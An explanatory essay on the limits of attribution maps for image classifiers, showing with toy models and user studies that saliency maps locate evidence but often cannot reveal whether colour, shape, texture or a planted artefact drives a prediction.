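Removing the object doesn't solve the problem either. If every pixel has a red value of 0.8 and a blue value of 0.2, model A outputs 0.6 and model B outputs 1. Painting the object black brings both outputs to 0, so the object gets a high score for both models.

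### The half of the calculation that is not in the map

By the chain rule, a model's sensitivity to a factor is the sum, over all input variables, of the gradient times the rate at which the variable changes with the factor. In the example, shifting the colour changes each red value at a rate of +1 and each blue value at a rate of −1. Over the four pixels, this gives

model A: 4 · (¼ · 1 + (−¼) · (−1)) = 2

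model B: 4 · (¼ · 1 + ¼ · (−1)) = 0

The map shows at most the gradients, and often only their size. The rates +1 and −1 describe how images change with colour, so you can't find them by analysing the network.

Dropping the signs is still standard practice. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) defines a saliency map as a plot of the derivative's absolute value. In the same passage, it suggests changing a cat's colour to see whether the cat score changes. This intervention shows whether colour matters to the score, which the map does not.

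Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so even the full calculation can miss colour. Suppose a network treats all shades of red alike but distinguishes red from blue. The result for a red object is then 0, even though painting it blue would change the predicted class.

Integrated Gradients can measure such a large change if the baseline is the same image with the object in another colour. Suppose the object's red and blue values are 0.8 and 0.2, and the baseline swaps them. Under model A, each pixel then gets 0.15 from red and 0.15 from blue, for a total of 1.2 over the object. Under model B, the two contributions cancel, and the total is 0. Each total equals the effect of the colour change on that model's output. However, someone has to recolour the object to create this baseline, and subtracting the model's outputs on the two images gives the same total without any attributions.

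### What signed colour channels would restore

Software could show a separate signed map for each colour channel instead of merging the channels into one map. Model A would then have positive scores in the red map and negative scores in the blue one, while model B would have positive scores in both. A viewer could infer that making the object redder and less blue raises A's output and leaves B's unchanged.

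The signs of attributions are useful for more than colour. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) compares two kinds of map for handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed which strokes counted for and against the answer "9". Deconvolution maps did not separate the two, so they could not show what counted against a 9. Signs help only if they are reliable, and Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP often gets them wrong.

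B-cos networks are built to produce explanations in colour. They receive six values for each pixel: red, green, blue, and 1 minus each of these. The six values add up to 3, so a black pixel carries as much signal as a white one. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) explains that training pushes the network's weights to align with the important parts of the input, so the proportions of the weights at a pixel can be translated back into a colour. *B-cosification* (2024) converts ordinary pretrained networks to this design. The converted networks could produce colour explanations straight away, but these were hard to interpret without the training that aligns the weights.

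A coloured explanation still doesn't prove that colour matters. The weights depend on the image, and training encourages them to reproduce the colours of whatever pixels the network uses. A network that recognises squares by shape could therefore produce a red explanation for a red square and a blue one for a blue square.

Colour is also the easiest case for signed channels, because people know roughly how recolouring an object changes its red, green and blue values, and the change is similar across the whole object. Changing other factors raises some pixel values and lowers others in patterns that are harder to recognise.

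### Shape, size, texture and blur

A white bar on a black background half covers the pixel at each end, so both end pixels are grey. Widening the bar at both ends brightens both pixels, while moving it to the right darkens the left one and brightens the right one. A model that averages the two pixels therefore responds to width, and a model that takes half their difference (right minus left) responds to position. Their gradients at the left and right ends are (½, ½) and (−½, ½), respectively. Without signs, both maps show two equally bright ends, which a viewer might also take as evidence that the model uses the bar's outline.

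The same ambiguity affects texture. Take four pixels in a row with the values 1, 0, 1, 0, which form a striped pattern. One model measures the stripes, and the other measures the average brightness:

f_stripes = (x_1 − x_2 + x_3 − x_4) / 4

f_brightness = (x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4) / 4

If we strengthen the pattern by raising the bright pixels and lowering the dark ones by d, the first model's output changes by d and the second's stays the same. The absolute gradients are ¼ everywhere for both models. The signed gradients differ, but only at the dark pixels, and signed Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always gives those pixels zero. Both models therefore get the same attributions: ¼, 0, ¼, 0. Summing over the region can't recover the difference between the models.

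Blur is harder still, because its effect depends on the image. Blurring moves each pixel towards the average of its neighbours, so it changes nothing in a plain area and has opposite effects on the two sides of an edge. A network that judges how sharp a photograph is might respond to edges all over the image, and its map could then look like the map of a network that uses outlines. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* notes that image statistics can be highly informative, so the evidence for a class doesn't have to be in one place.

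*Explaining in Style* (2021) argues that heatmaps are poor at explaining attributes that are not tied to a place, such as size and colour, and that they show which areas to change but not how to change them. The second criticism is more precise. The paper's example is eye size in a classifier of lions and cheetahs. An eye has a place, so a map can mark it, but the mark doesn't show whether a larger, rounder or darker eye would change the classifier's answer.

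In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) discuss a trained network's attribution map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker. The map marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of these features mattered, or how much they contributed compared with the feathers. Maps for other bird species also nearly always marked the head or upper body. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that viewers have to decide for themselves whether colour, texture, the shape of a part or its relative position mattered, and may decide wrongly.

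### Relations between parts, and missing parts

Some models respond to how two parts of an image relate. Suppose an image contains two objects, and let c_i be +1 if object i is red and −1 if it is blue. One model outputs c_1 · c_2, which is 1 if the colours match and −1 if they don't. Another outputs c_1 + c_2, which increases with the number of red objects. If both objects are red, each model's gradient is (1, 1), so even the signed maps are identical.

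Recolouring one object doesn't distinguish the models either, because both outputs fall by 2. If both objects turn blue, the first model's output returns to 1, while the second's falls to −2. Detecting a relation therefore requires changing the parts together as well as separately.

Missing features are also difficult to map, but for a different reason, since there may be nothing visible to highlight. *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction* (2026) studies networks that classify crystals by their extinction group, a set of symmetries that leave the same peaks out of a diffraction pattern. Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network concentrated on the tallest peaks, although missing peaks help tell the groups apart. Two transformers also attended to minor peaks. In a small follow-up, attention to the gaps between peaks was slightly higher for certain wrong answers than for correct ones,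 so attention to a gap doesn't prove that a network has interpreted it correctly. The paper treats the maps as only suggestive.

A gradient can be large where a peak is missing, because adding a peak there would change the output. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input value lose this information, because the input value there is close to zero. In photographs, the same multiplication can hide anything black.

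### A black square that the map missed

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, found such a case in a variational autoencoder. This kind of network compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Theirs compressed photographs of faces into 400 numbers. To measure a concept such as smiling, they subtracted the average code of images without a smile from the average code of images with one. An image's concept score is the dot product of this difference and the image's own code:

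z_c = mean(codes with the concept) − mean(codes without it)

S = z_c · z

The concept saliency map is the gradient of the concept score S with respect to the pixels. It shows which parts of the image affect that score.

Brocki and Chung used artificial squares to test how dark features affect the map. For each colour, blue and black, they took 20,000 images, half of them with a square. The concept scores clearly separated images with and without a square for both colours, so the code contained information about both squares. The map highlighted the blue square but marked only parts of the black square's edges. Dark glasses also stayed dark on the map, although the region around them lit up.

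Brocki and Chung suspected the gradient calculation, and a year later they identified the step responsible in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020). They examined Rectified Gradient, a method that discards small values as it works backwards through the network, then multiplies the result by the pixel values. They added a black square to a random half of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier to detect it. The classifier reached 99.8% accuracy on test images, and the square was the only cue it could have used. Yet Rectified Gradient gave every pixel in the square a score of exactly zero. When they left out the final multiplication, the square became visible in the map.

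Changing the pixel scale only changes which colour Rectified Gradient suppresses. Many classifiers use values from −0.5 to 0.5, which makes mid-grey zero. Brocki and Chung showed with photographs of grey owls that the method then suppressed mid-grey pixels.

This failure is more basic than the one in the two-model example, because the map misses the right place. It is also easier to fix. But even once it is fixed and the map highlights the square, a viewer still can't tell whether the classifier responds to the square's darkness, its even surface or its straight edges.

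Achtibat and colleagues also used a black artefact in a user study, training one classifier to rely on a thick black border around the image and another not to. Participants used explanations to judge whether the border had affected the prediction. With Integrated Gradients, they recognised the border's influence in 54% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 50%, about as well as by guessing, yet they were more confident than participants using any other method. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 75% and 53%. With the researchers' own method, which adds example images for the network's internal features, they were 89% and 73%. Participants knew in advance that the border was the possible cause, so they didn't have to work out which property mattered.

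### Where maps helped people predict a network

If maps show places but not properties, they should be most useful when the place alone gives the answer away. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well maps help people predict a network's decisions. They gathered data from 1,150 people online and analysed the results of 723 who passed their checks, about 240 for each of three tasks:

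- **Huskies and wolves.** The network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Participants had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves.** The network distinguished two plant families that can't be told apart by leaf shape. Participants, who were not botanists, had to find out what it used, such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused these two animals. Participants had to understand its mistakes.

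In the two animal tasks, the network was wrong about half of the images shown, so participants could not succeed by just naming the animal. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. While studying, each group saw maps from one of six attribution methods, control maps that marked eye-catching areas without using the network, or no explanation. Nobody saw maps of the test images, because a map might have given away the answer.

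Colin and colleagues divided each group's average accuracy by that of the group without explanations. A score above 1 means that the maps helped:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
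| Covering patches | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the husky task, participants correctly predicted about 62% of the network's answers without explanations and about 82% with Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad and covering patches also gave statistically significant improvements. For leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave significant improvements. None of the methods helped with the foxes.

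The husky result is good evidence that maps can reveal a factor when it occupies its own part of the image. The snow and the animal occupy different pixels, so a viewer who sees the background highlighted learns most of what they need. With foxes, though, a map might mark the ears of both species. As Colin and colleagues point out, knowing that the network uses the ears doesn't tell a viewer whether it responds to pointed or round ears, or to a narrow or broad base.

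They tested three possible reasons for the failure with foxes. One fitted better than the other two: maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. In the fox task, these regions were very similar for every method. Neither deletion scores nor the complexity of the maps, measured by compressed file size, explained the failure. If anything, methods with better deletion scores were slightly less useful to people.

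This supports the hypothesis that people lacked information about what mattered, but doesn't prove it. The correlation combines six methods on only three tasks, and the tasks differed in their networks, images and how hard the decisions were to predict. Participants without explanations were right about 60% of the fox images, compared with 75% of the leaves. Perhaps the network's mistakes followed no rule that anyone could learn from 15 examples.

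Later experiments tested the hypothesis more directly by giving people the missing information. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) added concepts, shown as groups of image crops that activate the network in a similar way. In the same test, CRAFT raised the score to 1.53 for huskies and wolves and 1.15 for leaves, but it scored 0.87 for foxes, worse than no explanation. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the husky and fox tasks as part of a study with 465 participants. Its own concept method scored 1.25 for huskies and wolves but 0.98 for foxes, where CRAFT scored 0.92.

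These results weaken the claim that missing information about properties caused the failure with foxes. The claim could still be true, because the concepts may have been the wrong ones or participants may have found them hard to apply. Geng and colleagues' fox task also left little room for improvement, because participants without explanations were already right 84% to 89% of the time. The two-model example still proves that a map can leave out the property, whether or not that omission explains a particular group's mistakes.

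### Maps as a way to find things, and many maps together

One defence of attribution maps is that they were only ever meant to locate things. Simonyan and colleagues introduced their map as a way to query a network about the "spatial support" of a class in an image. They used it to draw boxes around objects without training on marked object positions. In a 2013 competition, 46.4% of their answers were wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had been trained with marked positions. By this standard, a map that marks a red square succeeds even if it doesn't show that red matters.

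The defence is fair to the method but doesn't help its users much. Simonyan and colleagues also described their map as ranking pixels by their influence on the class score, and people who ask why a network gave an answer want to know what influenced it. In an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, viewers who saw maps described the network mainly in terms of object parts, so a map can affect how people explain a network, not only what they conclude about location.

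A better defence is that people can use more than one map. In the two-object example, we can use a second image to distinguish the model that compares colours from the one that counts red objects, because their signed gradients are the same when both objects are red but opposite when both are blue.

However, more maps don't always help. Each model's gradients are the same for every image, so the maps without signs for models A and B would remain identical however many images one collected. Signed Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would change with the colour. If the red and blue values switch from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, model A's total attribution goes from 0.6 to −0.6, while model B's stays at 1. But these totals are the models' outputs, so again one could find the difference without maps, by changing the colour and comparing the outputs.

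Maps are more informative when different values of a factor appear in different places in the same image. Suppose a scene contains a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle, and the map marks only the two red objects. Colour can explain this pattern, but shape can't. If the same objects stay marked after they swap positions, location is also an unlikely explanation.

In photographs that have not been arranged in this way, a pattern repeated across maps may show only a location. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) compares maps across many coins. Those for a convolutional network that recognises Hercules often highlighted a spot near the figures' legs. The paper infers that his legs must have a "somewhat distinctive appearance", but the network could be responding to their shape, their pose or something beside them. The maps for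 a vision transformer varied so much between similar coins that few patterns emerged.

Comparing maps also fails if the factors always occur together. In Scimeca and colleagues' training images, each class had its own colour, shape and size. Even if the maps for thousands of these images all marked the object correctly, a viewer could not tell from them which of the three factors the network used.

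## Can people discover an unknown factor from explanations?

People can sometimes use explanations to confirm a factor they already suspect, but there is little evidence that explanations lead them to one they had not considered. To test this, researchers train a classifier to rely on a known factor, show participants explanations of its behaviour, and check whether they find the factor. The results depend on what participants know at the start. Some receive a list of candidate factors, some hear which artefacts to look for, and some get no hint.

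### Two animals and a subtle colour cue

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) used Two4Two, a set of rendered images designed for experiments with people. The images show two kinds of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always in an extended position, while the other pair's position along the spine varies. This second pair sits closer to the middle of the body in a Peeky than in a Stretchy. Participants have never seen these animals before, so they can't rely on what they know about real ones, such as horses or dogs.

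A number from 0 to 1 describes the leg position. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so between these two values leg position doesn't indicate the class. In this range, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. Further from the range, the link between colour and class gradually disappeared. A network can gain accuracy by using colour when the legs are ambiguous, but a person looking through the images sees plenty of red and blue animals in both classes.

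The shape of the blocks varied in the opposite way. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but in the ambiguous zone the shape was random. Shape therefore correlated with the class but added no information beyond what the legs provided. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

The researchers then measured what the trained network relied on. They changed one factor at a time and recorded how often the predicted class flipped and how far the output moved. They also fitted a straight line that predicts the change in output from the change in the factor. R² is the share of the variation in output that this line accounts for:

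| Factor | Predictions that flipped | Median change in output | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

Colour was only useful for the few animals with ambiguous legs, which helps explain its low flip rate of 7.1%. Colour and background differ most clearly in R². Changing the background moved the output almost as far as changing the block shape, but in a random direction, whereas making an animal redder consistently pushed the output towards Stretchy. The experiment's answer key counts leg position, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. R² supports this division, but effect size alone would not, because bending the body moved the output slightly more than changing the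 block shape did.

### Three ways to explain the same network

The main experiment had 240 participants, all with an academic degree. They watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and then saw one of three displays.

The simplest display was a grid of 50 ordinary images in five columns, ranging from images the network confidently classified as Peeky to images it confidently classified as Stretchy. It showed no explanation beyond the network's outputs and served as the baseline for the other two displays.

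The second group saw counterfactuals. Each row showed one animal in five versions, altered step by step so that the output moved from one class to the other. The network is invertible, which means that it can turn an image into a list of features z and turn any such list back into an image. Its output is

f(x) = w·z + b

Adding αw to the features z raises the output by α(w·w), and running the network backwards from the new features produces the counterfactual image. The same network makes the prediction and generates this image, so the method doesn't depend on a separate image generator.

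The third group saw concepts that an algorithm had found in the network's internal activity. Each row showed five images, with the regions where one concept was present highlighted. The researchers chose the concepts that correlated best with the output, but these correlations were only between 0.21 and 0.34.

None of the groups saw pixel attribution maps, so the experiment applies to them only by analogy. Like those maps, the concept display explains the network by highlighting parts of images.

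Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the network and gave a written reason. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose answers showed copying or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Display | People | All five | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
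| Images sorted by output | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Highlighted concept regions | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the sorted images overall (P = 0.441). They did help with colour (P = 0.033), although the team had not planned the comparisons of single attributes in advance. The sorted images gave similar results for colour in two smaller samples. In a preliminary study by the same team, 49% of 43 people judged colour correctly, and in *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021), 43% of 30 people found a colour bias in an earlier version of the dataset. Sorting images by output therefore reveals this kind of cue to roughly half of viewers.

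The advantage of counterfactuals for colour looks smaller alongside the results for the background. With counterfactuals, 82.3% of participants called colour relevant and 21.0% wrongly called the background relevant, a difference of 61 percentage points. With sorted images, the figures were 59.2% and 4.2%, a difference of 55 points. Participants who saw counterfactuals were more likely to notice colour, but only slightly better at telling a relevant colour from an irrelevant one.

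The questions also named the five attributes, so all of these participants had to judge colour but did not have to think of it themselves. A person inspecting a real classifier would not have that help. The exclusions removed 21 of 80 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the sorted-image group. These unequal losses make the comparison less reliable, though they can hardly explain the large gap between concepts and the other displays.

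### Why highlighted regions misled people

The concept group scored 32%, below the 50% expected from random answers and the 60% they would have scored by calling all five attributes relevant. These participants were not just guessing, so something in the display must have misled many of them.

The written answers suggest that expectations about the highlighting misled some participants. Across the three groups, 38 people expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant in the concept group reasoned that if leg position mattered, only the legs and the ends of the spine would be highlighted. But "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", and the participant took this as evidence that leg position didn't matter. The position of the legs relative to the spine was in fact by far the most important factor, but it is a relation between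 parts, so no single patch corresponds to it.

Other participants understood that the highlighting was ambiguous. One noticed rows in which the animal was highlighted but the background was not, and concluded that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". This reading is correct, but it doesn't establish which of the three the model used. The earlier examples of models with identical maps showed that such ambiguity is mathematically possible, and here it confused people who were trying to identify the factor.

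The high error rate for the background is harder to explain. About 81% of the concept group called the background relevant, while only 32% called colour relevant. The concepts came from a layer with a coarse 8 by 8 grid, so highlighted areas could easily have extended past the edge of the animal. Participants may have taken this as a sign that the background mattered.

How far the result applies to pixel attribution maps depends on which of these problems caused the failure. Maps also have the problem of overlapping factors. But a map explains one output for one image, whereas the concept rows showed patterns only weakly related to the output. A map with a finer grid might also have led fewer people to blame the background. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that maps would fail to separate colour from shape, but we can't use it to predict how many people would get each answer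 wrong.

Some mistakes came from how participants reasoned rather than from the highlighting. In all three groups, some participants looked for a rule without exceptions and rejected colour because they had seen both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies. Most of them missed the colour bias. Others treated colour as a tendency, which helped them accept the exceptions. One wrote that "Peeky is more likely to be blue in colour". Better highlighting may not help viewers who expect a network to follow strict rules.

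### Counterfactuals that change too much

Counterfactuals caused a different error because they also changed the background a little. Of the participants who saw counterfactuals, 29 noticed no change in the background and called the background irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a change; 12 of them concluded that the background mattered, and 9 decided the change was too slight to count.

To check whether the changes were real, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to estimate each attribute's value from an image. Along a typical row of counterfactuals, leg position changed by 0.662, block shape by 0.624, animal colour by 0.440 and background colour by 0.045. The participants who saw the background change had noticed a real difference, but they were wrong to think the network used the background.

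The same measurements show that the amount of visible change is a poor guide to importance. Block shape changed more than colour, although the network relied on colour more. This is probably because block shape and leg position are correlated in the training images, so when a Peeky turns into a Stretchy, its blocks also become rounder, whether or not the network uses their shape.

More recent methods are designed to limit these side effects. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that a counterfactual should change a few features decisively instead of making many faint changes. Its method restores the original pixels in parts of the image at every step of the search. It also blocks changes it has already used, so if one counterfactual removes a bow tie, the next has to alter something else, such as a hat.

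Restoring pixels could remove the faint background changes that misled participants in the Two4Two experiment. It would be less useful for separating colour from block shape, because both affect the animal's pixels. Preventing later counterfactuals from repeating earlier changes might help more. If the first counterfactual recoloured the animal, the second could change its blocks. Only an experiment with people could show whether viewers then reach the right conclusion.

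### Artefacts that nobody has mentioned

The Two4Two participants knew that colour was a possible factor. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case in which the viewer doesn't know what to look for. In its example, an engineer receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the images.

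The team planted three artefacts: the tag "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each artefact marked one class of images, such as X-rays of children before puberty. The researchers used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on an artefact, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction changed to the marked class j:

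score = P( f(x with artefact) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

They called a network faulty, or "spurious", if this score exceeded 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

Three measures then compare attribution maps using SSIM, a standard index of how similar two images look. Adebayo and colleagues treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

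- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares a faulty network's map of an image containing the artefact with a key that marks only the artefact. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the maps that a faulty and a normal network produce for an image without the artefact. A high value is bad, because nothing in the faulty network's map would make a viewer suspicious.
- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the maps that the two networks produce for an image with the artefact. A high value is again bad, because the normal network then appears to rely on the artefact too.

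For the X-rays of hands, the results were:

| Artefact and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
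| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The known-signal values differ clearly between the tag and the blur. Someone who suspects the model uses the tag can look at an image containing one and see that the map marks it. The maps for blur hardly match the key, so even a viewer who suspects blur would find little in them to confirm it.

But a map that marks the tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. A further measure compares the normal network's map with the key for the tag. On the dog photographs, plain gradients scored 0.76 for the normal network and 0.71 for the faulty one, so the map matched the tag at least as well for the network that ignored it as for the one that depended on it. Guided backpropagation scored 0.81 for the normal network and 0.88 for the faulty one. It had the best known-signal score for the tag but also the most false alarms, as one would expect from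 a method that traces edges for any class.

The cause-for-concern values are less conclusive than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. They infer from these values that viewers get no warning from the maps when the artefact is absent from the image. But for every method except guided backpropagation, the values for the tag lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. The faulty and normal networks therefore produced noticeably different maps. Two normal networks might differ just as much, so a viewer can't conclude from the difference alone that anything is wrong, let alone that a tag is responsible.

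Two other kinds of explanation also depended on a good guess. TCAV, which needs the user to supply a concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It raised no false alarms, but its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks, so a doctor who tested only those would have learned nothing about the tag. Ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction could expose an artefact only if the user started from an image that contained it.

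Finding concepts automatically doesn't fully remove this dependence. ACE divides images into segments and uses the recurring ones as concepts, but Adebayo and colleagues found that segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### What informed and uninformed viewers concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible artefacts and told the others nothing. Participants saw the output of a dog classifier, with one of three kinds of explanation or with none, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

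| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Faulty network, uninformed | Faulty network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV rejected the faulty network, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV gives a score for a named concept, so people who knew about the artefacts could look for the relevant score. People with SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty network a 3 whether or not they knew about possible artefacts.

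The explanations had some effect on uninformed participants. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the median rating fell from 4 for the normal network to 3 for the faulty one, while people without explanations gave both networks a median of 4. The explanations may have made participants more cautious. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants haven't discovered the factor if they are cautious but can't say what is wrong.

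Willingness to recommend a network is also an indirect measure of whether people have discovered a factor it uses. In the pilot studies for Two4Two, people judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have noticed the artefact and not minded it. Asking people directly which factors matter, as Sixt and colleagues did, avoids this problem but tells them which factors to consider.

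### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that some explanations contain a lot of information about unknown artefacts. They objected that the earlier measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and lack a clear zero point. When they tested the known-signal measure, pure-noise heatmaps scored 0.965 and ideal heatmaps scored 1.

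Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier, here called the detector. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled by kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The detector's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

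The idea comes from information theory. If a detector is as good as possible, its average error, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two kinds of network. If the explanations are indistinguishable, D is 0 and the loss is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. If they never overlap, D is 1 and the loss is 0. Real detectors fall short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

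They tested networks that recognise shapes in two sets of synthetic images, dSprites and 3dshapes. The artefacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients, the detector's accuracy was:

| Artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
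| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The detector could identify almost every faulty network on 3dshapes even from heatmaps of unaffected images, which contain no artefact and belong to classes that the artefact never marked. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that a person would see no obvious sign of the problem in these heatmaps.

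This shows that explanations of images without the artefact can still carry a trace of the problem, which rules out one reading of the earlier result. The result about people still stands, because no people took part in this test. The artefact was also "unknown" only in a loose sense, since the detector learned from labelled explanations of networks with the same artefact. Somebody had to think of the artefact and train dozens of networks to rely on it. An engineer who has only one network and does not suspect an artefact would not have those examples.

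The traces may not describe what the network uses. Cardozo and colleagues built artificial heatmaps that marked exactly the right area. For unaffected images, these ideal heatmaps marked only the shape in both kinds of network, and the detector's accuracy was 0.49. The real heatmaps must therefore have differed between the two kinds of network in some way that correct heatmaps would not. The detector may have recognised a side effect of training on altered images. Detecting such a side effect could help screen networks for familiar artefacts, but it would not identify the factor.

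### Clinicians and a model biased by age

The most direct test of heatmaps in a realistic task is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. They saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

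One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician could, in principle, have worked out the factor from the heatmap, but would have had to notice the highlighted bone, connect it with age, and realise that the model was using age to predict pneumonia.

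Without a model, clinicians were right in 73.0% of diagnoses. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference was not significant, but its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit from heatmaps remains possible. The experiment measured diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many clinicians identified the bias. If many did, they still didn't avoid most of the drop in accuracy.

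### Recent studies that give part of the answer

User studies from 2025 and 2026 still use known biases, but several reveal the bias to participants or narrow the options they choose from. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a classifier's biases in written reports. In its user study, 100 online workers rated how well reports on classifiers trained with and without a gender bias reflected the presence or absence of that bias. This tests whether a report conveys the bias, and recognizing a bias in a report is easier than finding it in pictures. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts among those a model used, so they too could choose from candidates on the screen.

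*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. In a simulated parole task, the explanation gives the size and direction of the model's overall bias and each feature's contribution to it. People can act on this explanation without discovering the bias themselves, but someone must have measured it first.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) examined whether people notice a bias on their own, using job-style candidate profiles instead of images. Three groups received different amounts of explanation for a model that discriminated by race or gender. The fullest version added charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The researchers then searched participants' written answers for signs that they had noticed the discrimination. According to the title,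 the added material led to unjustified support for the model. More explanation can therefore make people less likely to discover a factor if the extra details reassure them without exposing it.

Software can also propose the factors. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent instructed to list several hypotheses about a classifier's bias and test each one by experiment. The agent's instructions include the example of a dog classifier that favours white dogs.

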